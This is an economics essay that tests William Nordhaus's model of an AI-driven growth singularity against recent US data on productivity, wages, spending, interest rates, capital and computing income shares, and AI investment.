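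### Could a threshold hide the signs?

These tests assume that acceleration would start gradually. A commenter on a LessWrong post about Nordhaus's paper objected that it might not. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly once its abilities pass some threshold, the effect "is almost by definition invisible in present data". The economy would look normal until then, even if the threshold were close.

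The objection is correct, but it applies to a different model from Nordhaus's. His has no threshold, because computers improve at a constant rate and their share of income rises from the start. His tests can show that this gradual process is slow or absent, but they can't rule out a sudden one later, because the data before a threshold would look the same as if there were no threshold.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly the signs could change. It models the American economy from 2026 to 2030 under different assumptions about AI. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, or nearly 4 percentage points a year. That is about eight times the rate Nordhaus found after 2000. His tests would detect such a change within a year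 or two, but would give hardly any warning before it began.

One reasonable reply is that slow trends are still evidence about timing. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter sorted Nordhaus's results into two classes. The first is that productivity isn't accelerating, as it would in a singularity. The second is that the trends in capital and information technology are compatible with a singularity, but only over a century or more. This grouping is close to what the identities imply and is a better summary than a count of the seven test results.

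The commenter took both classes as evidence against a singularity soon. Based only on economic arguments of this kind, the commenter put the probability of a singularity by 2100 at somewhat under 50%, with a meaningful chance of an early one. One reason was that periods of acceleration and stagnation tend to persist. An economy that has stagnated for about 40 years will probably stagnate for a while longer, which the commenter thought should delay forecasts from longer historical trends by at least 20 to 40 years. The commenter also thought that Nordhaus's data covered a fairly short period and that his model relied on strong assumptions about how technology would change.

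The sign of a test for accelerating growth can depend on the period it covers. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while the growth of total world output has accelerated greatly over 10,000 years. The difference is partly due to a change in how growth worked. For most of history more output meant more people, who had more ideas, but that link broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Someone who expects AI to restore the link, by letting output buy more workers and researchers, has reason to consider the longer period, while the recent data are more relevant for someone who expects information capital to work as it has since the 1960s.

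Anyone who uses the threshold objection to dismiss trends before the threshold as evidence against a model cannot then cite those trends as evidence for it. They have to base the case for an approaching singularity on evidence about AI itself.

### The Stanford tracker

Nordhaus hoped that his tests would become a "running scoreboard". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched something close to one on 10 June 2026, as part of a set of indicators of AI's economic effects. Its page, *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), keeps three of the six tests from the 2021 article: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital.

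The lab dropped σ because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret, and dropped unrecorded productivity growth because no regular source measures it. It dropped the capital-output ratio because the predicted direction is unclear. Some kinds of capital may accumulate before automation raises output much, which would raise the ratio. But once growth depends on capital alone, each unit of capital should produce ever more output, and the ratio should fall. Nordhaus's equations also imply a falling ratio if capital is counted in machines, without adjusting for quality, because output per machine eventually rises at the rate h.

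The tracker has 12 indicators, including additions such as real interest rates, electricity generation and growth in total output. One of the more unusual additions measures the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. If that share reached 100%, machines would be making electronics with no human labour at any stage.

The scoring rules improve on a plain sign test because they allow for normal variation. For each indicator, the lab:

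1. fits a straight trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019, allowing for the tendency of high or low values to persist from one period to the next;
2. simulates many alternative histories from that fit, and estimates the trend again in each one, so that uncertainty about the trend carries through;
3. projects each simulation past 2019 around a flat line, set at the trend's value in 2010;
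4. compares the latest one-year average with the range of simulated values.

A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and a value from the 80th up to the 95th counts as mild evidence. Values at or below the 20th percentile are contradictory, and those between the 20th and 80th are neutral.

The choice of 2010 as the baseline strongly affects the ratings. An indicator that has risen steadily since the 1990s will by now be well above its 2010 level, so it can score as strong evidence even if its trend hasn't changed recently. The lab chose this deliberately because it regards the persistence of a trend as evidence. A strong rating therefore doesn't show a break caused by AI. Both indicators with that rating, the capital share and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing long upward trends.

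Even if nothing had changed since 2010, each of the 12 indicators would have about a 20% probability of scoring mild or strong by chance, so two or three would do so on average. The indicators are also far from independent. Output growth, output per hour and TFP growth all score neutral, but they overlap so much that they amount to little more than one observation.

*AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, reports no evidence of transformation in seven indicators, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two as of May 2026. In the 1 July update, the counts were six, four and two because real interest rates had moved from no evidence to mild evidence. No indicator was contradictory in either version, and the lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation either time.

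## Are productivity, wages, spending and interest rates moving as the models predict?

American productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, which is the direction Nordhaus's model predicts. But the pickup has only brought growth back to about its post-war average. Nordhaus found that TFP in private business grew 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend. Growth rose after 1990, fell back after the mid-2000s, and was no higher over the whole of 1990–2012 than it had been earlier. The figures for private business in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) carry the record forward:

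| Annual growth | TFP | Output per hour | Output | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 1.1% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 0.4% |

TFP growth has nearly doubled since the previous business cycle but is still below Nordhaus's long-run average. Growth in output per hour has also risen, to about its long-run average. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm business grew 2.3% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5% in the previous cycle and 2.2% since 1947.

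The difference between the last two cycles could be chance. In FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series from the St. Louis Fed, TFP grew 3.9% in 2021 and fell 1.1% in 2022. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points around its trend, as assumed earlier for the sign tests, a gap of 0.8 points between a 12-year average and a seven-year one would occur about 13% of the time with no change in the trend.

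Figures for single quarters are even noisier. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* put trend growth in output per hour at 2.5% and reported a stronger case for a revival. Soon afterwards, Quartz (2026) reported that the official estimate for that quarter had dropped from 0.8% to 0.3%, at an annual rate. The estimate for the third quarter rose from 3.6% to 4.9%.

### Did AI cause the pickup?

Erik Brynjolfsson, director of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, thinks AI is starting to show in the productivity figures (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). In February 2026 the US government cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Output was still growing well, so output per worker must have risen faster than the earlier figures implied. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double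 the average of the past decade. He believes firms spent years reorganising around AI, which held measured productivity down, and are now entering a "harvest phase". He wants to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend.

The official figure for productivity growth in 2025 turned out lower, at 2.2% in private nonfarm business, down from 3.0% in 2024. This slowdown is weak evidence against the claim that the productivity gains began to arrive in 2025, since it covers only one year.

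*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a CSIS report by Philip Luck, instead attributes the recent rise in US productivity growth to firms running down a surplus of workers they kept in 2020 and 2021. Luck finds that output is growing about as fast as it did in 2013–2019, while annual growth in labour input is about 1.3 percentage points lower. Growth in hours later slowed most in the industries with the largest surplus. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicts which industries slowed their hours growth or became more productive. Luck also cites a San Francisco Fed measure of total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, which grew only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

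The comparison between industries is the best evidence in this dispute, because a general pickup has many possible causes while AI should help its heaviest users first. But the industry data stop in 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since then. Another of Luck's arguments depends on the choice of baseline. He finds that capital input has grown more slowly than in 2013–2019, which would be odd if firms were buying many labour-saving machines. The bureau's figures show it growing 2.6% a year since 2019, slightly faster than the 2.4% of 2007–2019.

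*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, sorts industries into three groups by exposure to AI. Output per hour has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes information and finance, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady. If AI were driving aggregate productivity growth, the gap between the groups' growth rates should be widening.

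Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, takes a middle position. He told the Chinese journalist Feng Difan (冯, 2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), that AI had perhaps added half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Output per hour is now about 5% higher than it would have been at the previous cycle's pace, so by Furman's estimate AI accounts for roughly a tenth of the pickup. In the same article, the INSEAD economist Ilian Mihov denies that TFP contributed at all to productivity growth in 2024 and 2025, but the official accounts attribute half of the 3.0% growth in 2024 and more than a third of the growth in 2025 to TFP.

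Total output has not accelerated much. It grew 2.7% a year from 2019 to 2025 and 2.6% in the latest year, well below the 4.0% of the 1990s. Nordhaus's singularity concerns total output, so productivity growth that comes mainly from slower growth in hours worked does not bring it closer.

### What data centres have added

So far AI has affected GDP mostly through spending. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data-centre construction. The construction has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported and imports do not count towards GDP. Rising share prices, which encourage households to spend, bring the total to about 0.6% and have lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. These estimates leave out any gain in productivity,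 and Furman calls the signs of such a gain "debatable and not large".

The true effect could be larger. In *What If?*, Furman warns that the Fed's model tends to show small responses, partly because its parameters come from calmer times. But even an effect twice as large would be a rise in the level of GDP caused by extra demand, while Nordhaus's model is about supply.

The imports expose a weakness in testing his model on one country. The model describes a closed economy that builds its own machines, but a good part of that loop now runs through the Asian factories that make chips and memory. If the loop sped up, world output might accelerate before American output did.

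### How much growth could the statistics miss?

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that Silicon Valley was producing an explosion of productivity that nobody had a good way to measure. Mismeasurement is a reasonable concern because statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so if they miss a fall in price or an improvement in quality, they understate output. For example, an index that adds mobile phones late misses their early price falls, and the improvements in each new model are hard to value. The torch, map and weather forecast on a phone are free, so they add nothing to GDP.

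Nordhaus tried to put an upper limit on the growth that official statistics miss. Businesses accounted for 77% of American spending on information technology in 2002. If an airline uses free internet services to fill more seats, the gain appears in the airline's own productivity even if the statistics undervalue the services. The statistics can entirely miss only the gains from consumers' purchases, which were the other 23% of the spending and about 2.5% of GDP. He then supposed that official figures understated productivity growth in those products by 10 percentage points a year, a figure he considered surely too high.

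In the 2015 paper, Nordhaus gives the resulting error in aggregate growth as 0.025 percentage points a year, but 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%, so the figure should be ten times as large.

His estimate for free services has a similar slip. He assumed that 245 million adults each spend 1.5 hours a day online, a third of it for personal purposes, and that an hour online is worth $9 more than whatever it replaced. That comes to about $400 billion a year:

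245 million × 0.5 hours × $9 × 365 days ≈ $402 billion

Nordhaus reports $135 billion, a third of the correct total, perhaps because he applied the one-third share for personal use twice. The correct total is about 2.2% of GDP in 2015. If it grew from zero over the 20 years from 1995, official growth figures were too low by about 0.11 percentage points a year, rather than his 0.04.

The corrected limits add up to about 0.36 points a year, more than five times what he thought. That is still far too little to hide an economy near a singularity. But if information capital started with 5% of income, growth in his model would accelerate by only about half a point in the first 30 years, and an error of 0.36 points could hide most of that.

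Measurement error could distort the trend in growth only if the error had grown, because a constant error lowers every year's growth equally. Nordhaus doubted that it had grown. He cited Robert Gordon's argument that older inventions such as indoor plumbing, antibiotics and electricity brought much larger unmeasured benefits than information technology has. He also saw no consistent way to count such benefits in full, since the total value of water, compared with having none, is the value of life itself.

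The argument about business purchases is weaker for AI, because it works only when the purchaser's own output is easy to measure. An airline can count its passengers, but in many services, as Soto and colleagues point out, statisticians infer output from revenue, so falling prices can distort it. If a law firm used AI to handle twice as many cases for the same total fees, and the price index missed the drop in price per case, the gain would be missing from the firm's measured productivity as well. So far there is no sign of broad gains even where measurement is good. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025.

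### Wages

In the model wages should accelerate along with output. Nordhaus measured hourly compensation, including benefits, and found that it did so only briefly:

| Growth of real compensation per year | 1960–1990 | 1990–2000 | 2000–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Private business | 2.3% | 2.6% | 1.5% |

He divided pay by the price of output, which is the right comparison for a firm deciding whether to hire a worker or buy a machine. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides pay by consumer prices, which matter more to the worker. By the Bureau's measure, real hourly compensation in nonfarm business rose 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose 2.4%.

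Part of this gap arises because the two measures use different prices, so the 0.7% can't be added directly to Nordhaus's table. But wages on his measure equal productivity multiplied by the labour share. The labour share is at its lowest level on record, so it has fallen since 2019, and wages on his measure have therefore grown more slowly than productivity over that period, at less than 2.3% a year.

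Each percentage point that the labour share has lost since 2019 lowers this ceiling by almost 0.3 percentage points a year. If the share fell by less than about three points, wages have grown faster than the 1.5% a year of 2000–2013, and the models would pass this test by a small margin. Either way, wages have grown more slowly than in the 1990s, so there is no sign over three decades of the ever-faster wage growth in Nordhaus's simulation.

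### Consumer spending

Cost euphoria requires people to spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest. To test this, Nordhaus divided American consumption into as many as 90 categories, such as owner-occupied housing and food eaten on the farm, and regressed the change in spending on each category on the change in its relative price. The elasticity of demand is one minus the coefficient. For example, if a 1% rise in price increases spending by 0.19%, the quantity bought must have fallen by 0.81%, so the elasticity is 0.81. A positive coefficient means that demand is inelastic, as in Baumol's cost disease.

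| Period | Coefficient | t-statistic | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–1948 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 1948–1969 | 0.90 | 2.59 | 0.10 |
| 1969–1990 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| 1990–2013 | −0.17 | −1.58 | 1.17 |
| All four, pooled | 0.19 | 2.10 | 0.81 |

Nordhaus scored the test as negative based on the pooled result, which is barely statistically significant. But pooling hides a change between periods. The coefficient for 1990–2013 is lower than the one for 1948–1969 by more than chance would easily explain, and it has the sign that cost euphoria requires. It isn't significantly different from zero, so spending shares in the latest period seem hardly to respond to prices in either direction. That period surely matters more for a forecast than the 1950s, when hardly any of the goods in question existed.

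The method may also make demand look less elastic than it is. It treats price changes as the cause and spending as the effect. But as people get richer, they want more of some things, such as health care. This extra demand can raise spending and price together, producing a positive coefficient that does not reflect substitution. Nordhaus assumed that such income effects were unrelated to price trends.

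The results for six information goods are mixed. The last column applies the same logic to each good, attributing all of the change in its share of spending to the change in its price.

| Category | Price change per year | Change in spending share per year | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information equipment | −21.1% | +4.7% | 1.2 |
| Internet | −5.4% | +24.7% | 5.6 |
| Telecommunications (first series) | −2.9% | −1.3% | 0.6 |
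| Telecommunications (second series) | −6.3% | +3.3% | 1.5 |
| Video equipment | −11.1% | −1.8% | 0.8 |
| Photographic equipment | −3.2% | −6.1% | −0.9 |

The figure for computers almost exactly matches the 1.25 in Nordhaus's example. The figures for the internet and photography can't be responses to price, since households were connecting to the internet for the first time and stopped buying cameras because their phones had them. Together, the six goods took a growing share of spending while their prices fell, but new products explain much of that growth, and Nordhaus found no consistent pattern of elastic demand across the six.

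The effect of shifts in spending is small in any case. For a dozen well-measured industries, equal to about a third of GDP, he calculated that these shifts had reduced consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Most of the reduction came from petrol, which people keep buying when it becomes expensive. Without petrol, the reduction was 0.015 points.

### Interest rates

Nordhaus did not include interest rates in his tests. In 2015 he mistakenly said that the return on capital and real interest rates would fall to zero, quoting John Maynard Keynes on the "euthanasia of the rentier", when capital is so plentiful that its owners can no longer charge for it. That outcome fits an economy with σ below one, but when σ is above one, the return eventually rises at the rate h for as long as machines improve.

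The return on capital would be very high by the time growth reached 20%. In his simulation, capital then earns 80% of income and the number of machines grows 15% a year. If 10% of machines wear out each year and people save 20% of output, investment must equal 25% of the capital stock, so output is 1.25 times the capital stock. Capital's 80% share of that output equals 100% of the capital stock, so the return after depreciation is 90% a year. With a return that high, people would probably save more than 20% of their income, which would make growth even faster.

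The slip affects Nordhaus's conclusion about inequality. He wrote that Thomas Piketty's condition for growing inequality, a return on capital above the growth rate, would definitely not hold. In this example the return is 90% and growth is 20%, so the condition holds.

Savers' expectations could raise interest rates long before machines did. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today, and will lend only at a high rate. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab credits Trevor Chow and colleagues with a formal version of this argument in 2025, a paper by Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish. In the standard theory of saving:

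real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth of consumption

Here θ measures how much people dislike having more to spend in some years than in others. With 1% impatience and a θ of one, expected growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 20% implies 21%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish add that fear of human extinction would raise rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. In their data from many countries, real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. Low long-term rates would then mean that investors expect neither very fast growth nor extinction soon.

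This tests what investors believe, and they may be wrong. They may also have beliefs that the equation leaves out. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, which lowers rates, and investors who expect the gains to go to other people have no reason to save less.

A small probability of explosive growth would also be hard to detect in interest rates. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 20% in five years and stay there. With a θ of one, this adds only about 0.6 points to the ten-year real rate. A 50% chance would add about 3.5 points, which would be easy to detect.

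The Stanford Digital Economy Lab bases its mild rating for real interest rates on the yield of ten-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds. In July 2026 it judged that yield elevated but "not decisively outside of the historical distribution". A yield at that level is consistent with a small probability of explosive growth, but also with more ordinary causes. Furman argues that data-centre construction and the stock-market boom are pushing interest rates up by adding demand to an economy that already had full employment and above-target inflation. AI can therefore raise real rates even if no investor expects growth to accelerate.

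## Is capital, and computing capital in particular, taking a larger part of the economy?

Capital as a whole is taking a larger part of American income, but computers took a smaller part from 2000 until at least the start of the AI boom. Nordhaus found that the capital share rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year after 1990 and by 0.4 to 0.5 points a year after 2000. The faster pace has continued. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby 2026) collects official figures showing that the labour share of nonfarm business output was 63.9% in early 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now puts it at 52.7% for the third quarter of 2026, revised down from 53.0%. If capital's share includes all other income, it has therefore risen from 36.1% to 47.3%, or 0.42 points a year.

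The US labour share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall only in 2001, according to a speech by Federal Reserve official Michael Barr summarised in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). By 2001, computers had been improving rapidly for half a century.

A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income (the total income earned in the country), also fell to a record low of 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. This figure is lower than the bureau's partly because it counts none of the income of the self-employed as pay. Corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business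 Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

The capital share has risen too fast for the early stages of Nordhaus's model, so most of the rise must have some other cause.

### Housing, markups and measurement

Housing is one possible explanation for a rise in capital's share of income. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, found that housing accounted for the whole long-run increase in the G7 countries from 1948 to 2010, measuring income after depreciation. Housing's contribution to the capital share rose from about 3% of income to 9%, while the contribution of the rest of the private economy fell from 23% to 20%. Outside housing, the capital share fell steeply in the 1970s and later recovered.

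Rognlie argues that landlords and homeowners received a larger part of income because land became scarcer, homes became more expensive to build, and people do not cut back much on housing when rents rise. Nordhaus's model instead requires capital's share to rise because capital becomes plentiful.

But housing cannot explain much of the recent decline in the American labour share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes the rental value of owner-occupied homes from its business figures, and the labour share in those figures has still fallen by 11 points.

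Markups could explain more of it. When a firm charges more than its costs of labour and capital, the excess counts as capital income even though no machine has replaced anyone. Labour's share of income is then its share of costs divided by the ratio of price to cost. If labour's share of costs had stayed at 63.9% and prices had started equal to costs, a 21% markup would bring labour's share of income down to 52.7%. That is a large increase, so markups probably aren't the only cause. But Rognlie split American capital income outside housing into returns on equipment, structures and land, plus a remainder he interpreted as markups, and the remainder accounted for most of the movement in both directions.

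Recent figures are consistent with capital taking a larger share of the economy. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose 18.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while their labour cost per unit fell 0.8%. But profits include the return on machines that firms own, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the rise came from markups and how much from returns to capital.

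The largest profit increases were not clearly concentrated in computing either. *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker 2026) compares profits in 2019 with those in the second quarter of 2026. They rose 303% in computers and electronics and 270% in the information industry, while GDP in current dollars rose 53.5%. But they also rose 292% in chemicals (largely drugs) and 590% in fossil fuels.

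Some of the rise in the capital share may come from how it is measured. The bureau has to divide the income of the self-employed between labour and capital, and it does so by assuming that they earn the same hourly pay as employees. Rognlie cites work by Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin showing that this method probably exaggerates the fall in the labour share.

Depreciation also affects capital's share of income. Suppose investors require an 8% return. A building worth $100 that loses 2% of its value a year must earn $10 a year, while $100 worth of servers that lose 25% a year must earn $33. Both leave their owners $8 after depreciation, but a shift from buildings to servers raises capital's gross share, which is measured before depreciation. The gross share is the right one for testing Nordhaus's production function because it reflects how firms produce. The net share, which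 has generally risen less, is the right one for measuring how much income capital owners can spend.

### Capital prices and the capital-output ratio

By Nordhaus's figures, the price of capital goods relative to wages fell 1.4% a year before 1990 and 1.5% a year in the 1990s, but only 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2012.

These averages cover everything from office blocks to lorries, and official statistics have no separate price for AI capital. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) propose a quality-adjusted price for the services of AI capital, covering chips, software and models together. In the long run, this price should fall relative to other goods at a rate roughly equal to the productivity advantage of the industry that makes AI. That rate of decline would directly measure what Nordhaus calls h, the rate at which information capital improves.

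In the real economy, a surge in demand can also raise the price of machines for a while, and the price test might then fail because firms were racing to install AI. This can't happen in Nordhaus's model, where one unit of output always buys one machine. Soto and colleagues show that the cost of computing power on leading AI chips has dropped steeply, but memory is becoming a bottleneck as models grow.

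The model requires the real capital-output ratio to rise, but it has not. Nordhaus found a slight decline for total private capital. This result depends on how capital is added up. His ratio uses the capital stock, in which a dollar's worth of buildings counts as much as a dollar's worth of servers. The official productivity accounts measure capital input, which weights each asset by what it would cost to rent, so the servers count for about three times as much in the example above.

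The long-run result for capital input is more favourable, since it appears to have grown about 1% a year faster than output in American private business from 1950 to 2023. This follows from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which divides productivity growth in that period into a part that augments labour, which grew 2.3% a year, and a part that augments capital, which fell 1.0% a year. The paper attributes the fall to automation, which spreads capital over more tasks, and not to machines getting worse. The estimate for capital input hardly depends on σ as long as income shares are roughly stable, because effective capital must then grow about as fast as output, and capital input must grow faster to make up for its falling productivity.

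That advantage has nearly disappeared. In the official accounts, capital input has outgrown output by less than 0.2% a year since 2007.

### A rising share and a flat ratio

A rising capital share and a capital-output ratio that is flat or falling cannot both fit Nordhaus's model. In a CES function, capital's share of income depends only on the ratio of effective capital to output:

capital share = a × (AK/Y)^ρ

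This follows from capital's marginal product and holds for any amount of labour. If σ is above one, ρ is positive, so the share can rise only if effective capital grows faster than output. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so the share rises when effective capital grows more slowly than output.

The capital share has risen by a factor of 1.31 in the 26.5 years since early 2000, or about 1.0% a year. In the formula, dividing that rate by ρ gives the growth rate of AK/Y that would produce this rise.

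| σ | ρ | Growth of AK/Y needed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1 | +1.0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | +2.0% |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | +5.1% |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | −4.1% |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1.0% |
| 0.3 | −2.33 | −0.4% |

If the elasticity of substitution (σ) were 1.25, Nordhaus's value, effective capital would have had to outgrow output by 5.1% a year. Even if machines and workers were perfect substitutes, it would have had to outgrow output by 1.0% a year, several times what the official accounts show since 2007. A σ between 0.3 and 0.5 comes closer to the accounts, since it requires only a slow decline in the ratio of effective capital to output.

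σ need not be that low, because the formula assumes that every input earns its marginal product. If markups caused most of the rise in the capital share, the rise is weak evidence about σ. Rognlie found a similar mismatch in a different way. Outside housing, the capital share and the ratio of capital to income did not move together, which he took as evidence against the idea that accumulation had raised capital's share. Either σ is below one or the capital share rose for reasons outside the model, so the rise does not support a σ above one, although Nordhaus scored it as a pass.

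In the model, A includes every improvement in capital, but the official figures include only those that statisticians recognise. This measurement error could reconcile the model with the figures at σ = 1.25 only if statisticians were missing almost 5% a year of improvement in the average piece of capital, including buildings, which seems implausible.

A better defence is that Nordhaus's K includes only information capital, so the formula should apply to the income from computers and software rather than to these totals.

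### Computers, software and research

Nordhaus tested information capital by measuring its share of the capital stock in current dollars. The result combined a falling share for computers with a rising share for software and research.

Both trends have since moved in the model's favour. *The Takeoff Tracker* from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that information-processing equipment's share of business equipment has recovered to a level last seen in the early 2000s. Software and research together are still growing as a share of business assets. This is a loose measure of information capital because it includes research with little connection to computing, such as drug development. The lab also tracks software as a share of software and research combined, which has also been rising since the pandemic.

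The latest figures do not show computers taking a larger share of income, although a larger share of the capital stock should lead to one. Jones and Tonetti use 2024 data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics to trace the share of private business income paid to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Firms have far more computing power than they had in 2000 but spend a smaller share of their income on it, which Jones and Tonetti note is what an elasticity below one predicts.

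How far below one? The decline itself gives a rough answer. Bontadini and colleagues set out the standard relation between income shares and prices, which for computers and all other inputs is:

change in log(computers' income / other income) = (σ − 1) × fall in the log relative price of computing

When computers' share falls from 4.3% to 3.0% over about 23 years, the left-hand side is −0.37, or −1.6% a year. That implies a σ of about 0.84 if the price of computing fell 10% a year relative to other inputs, and about 0.92 if it fell 20% a year. With Nordhaus's σ of 1.25 and a price decline of 10% a year, computers' share would have risen to more than 7%.

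The fall is therefore evidence against σ above one, but it was too slow to suggest that computers and other inputs are strong complements. Jones and Tonetti can still assume that tasks are very hard to substitute for one another because, in their model, automation keeps giving computers new tasks, which offsets much of the income share that computers lose as their prices fall.

The rise in the 1990s is also a reason not to read too much into any single value of σ. Computers' share of income went up even though they were getting cheaper then too, presumably because firms were finding new uses for them so quickly that purchases grew faster than prices fell.

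Bontadini and colleagues also observe that the income share of software-related assets has been increasing. If spending has moved from hardware to software, the share of information capital as a whole has fallen less than computers' share, and may even have risen. Because Nordhaus's K includes software, the fall in computers' share, though strong evidence about hardware, is weaker evidence about his model.

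Cloud computing makes these shares harder to measure. A firm that buys a server records an investment, but a firm that rents the same capacity records a current expense. A server in an American data centre still counts towards the national capital stock, but its income appears in the provider's industry rather than the user's. High profits in software industries may therefore partly reflect computing used in banks, shops and hospitals. Bontadini and colleagues add that a few firms account for most investment in frontier AI, so the national figures could change because of what those firms do, even if there is hardly any substitution elsewhere.

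They also warn that a firm has to reorganise its work, retrain people and change its procedures before it benefits from AI. Until then, its income shares respond less to cheap AI than they eventually will, so the measured σ could be too low.

There is also no sign yet that machines are doing more of the work of building machines. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that capital's share of spending on electronics, counted across the whole supply chain, is flat or falling slightly.

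### Has AI investment reversed the decline?

Jones and Tonetti's series ends before most of the AI spending began. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their spending was flat at about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, and has risen steeply since.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
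|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| As a share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| As a share of US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |
| Capital stock at year end, $ billion | 620 | 687 | 896 | 1,427 | 2,160 |
| Income that stock must earn, as a share of US GDP | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.2% |

The first three rows come from Wachter and Wachter. The fourth follows from their assumption that a quarter of this capital wears out each year. The last adds an 8% return, so each $100 of capital must earn $33 a year.

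Judging by the last row, the spending had hardly affected computing's share of income by the end of 2025, when the required income was only about 0.2 points of GDP higher than in 2022. The fall from 4.3% to 3.0% of private business income equals about one point of GDP, because private business produces roughly three-quarters of GDP. If the forecasts are right and the investment earns a normal return, the five firms' spending would reverse about 70% of that fall by the end of 2026 and all of it during 2027.

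These figures are generous because the firms' spending is worldwide, while the GDP is American, and because the spending includes warehouses and ordinary offices. Buildings also last much longer than four years, so they need to earn less each year to recover their cost. But the figures also leave out some investment. Soto and colleagues point out that the largest firms increasingly lease data centres, which keeps part of the investment out of their reported spending. Wachter and Wachter estimate that xAI and four smaller data-centre companies spent another $38 billion in 2025.

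The 2027 figure is particularly uncertain because none of the five firms had given formal guidance for that year. Wachter and Wachter estimated it from contracts, lease commitments and revenue targets. The last row shows how much the capital must earn for its owners to break even, which may be more than customers will pay.

A lasting reversal in computing's income share would be the clearest sign so far in Nordhaus's favour. During the dot-com boom, computers' share rose by 0.6 percentage points, then fell by more than twice as much. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in that boom, well below the AI spending forecast for 2026. A few years of heavy spending could just be another rush to equip firms for new uses, but an elasticity below one would be difficult to defend if computing's share stayed high for a decade while its price kept falling.

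Wachter and Wachter use the spending to infer how much more productive the firms expect AI to become. Their reasoning is that managers would not invest so much unless they expected at least to break even. In their model the economy has an AI sector and a non-AI sector, each with a Cobb-Douglas production function, and the amount of capital that a sector wants is proportional to its productivity. The calculation then takes three steps:

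1. Before the boom, spending of $155 billion a year just replaced worn-out capital. At 25% depreciation, the stock was $620 billion.
2. From 2024 to 2027 the five firms spend $2,452 billion in total. In the simplest version of the model, they expand the stock to its new level in the first year and then replace what wears out for three more.
3. The spending matches if the new stock is 2.7 times the old one, so productivity in the AI sector must also have risen by a factor of about 2.7.

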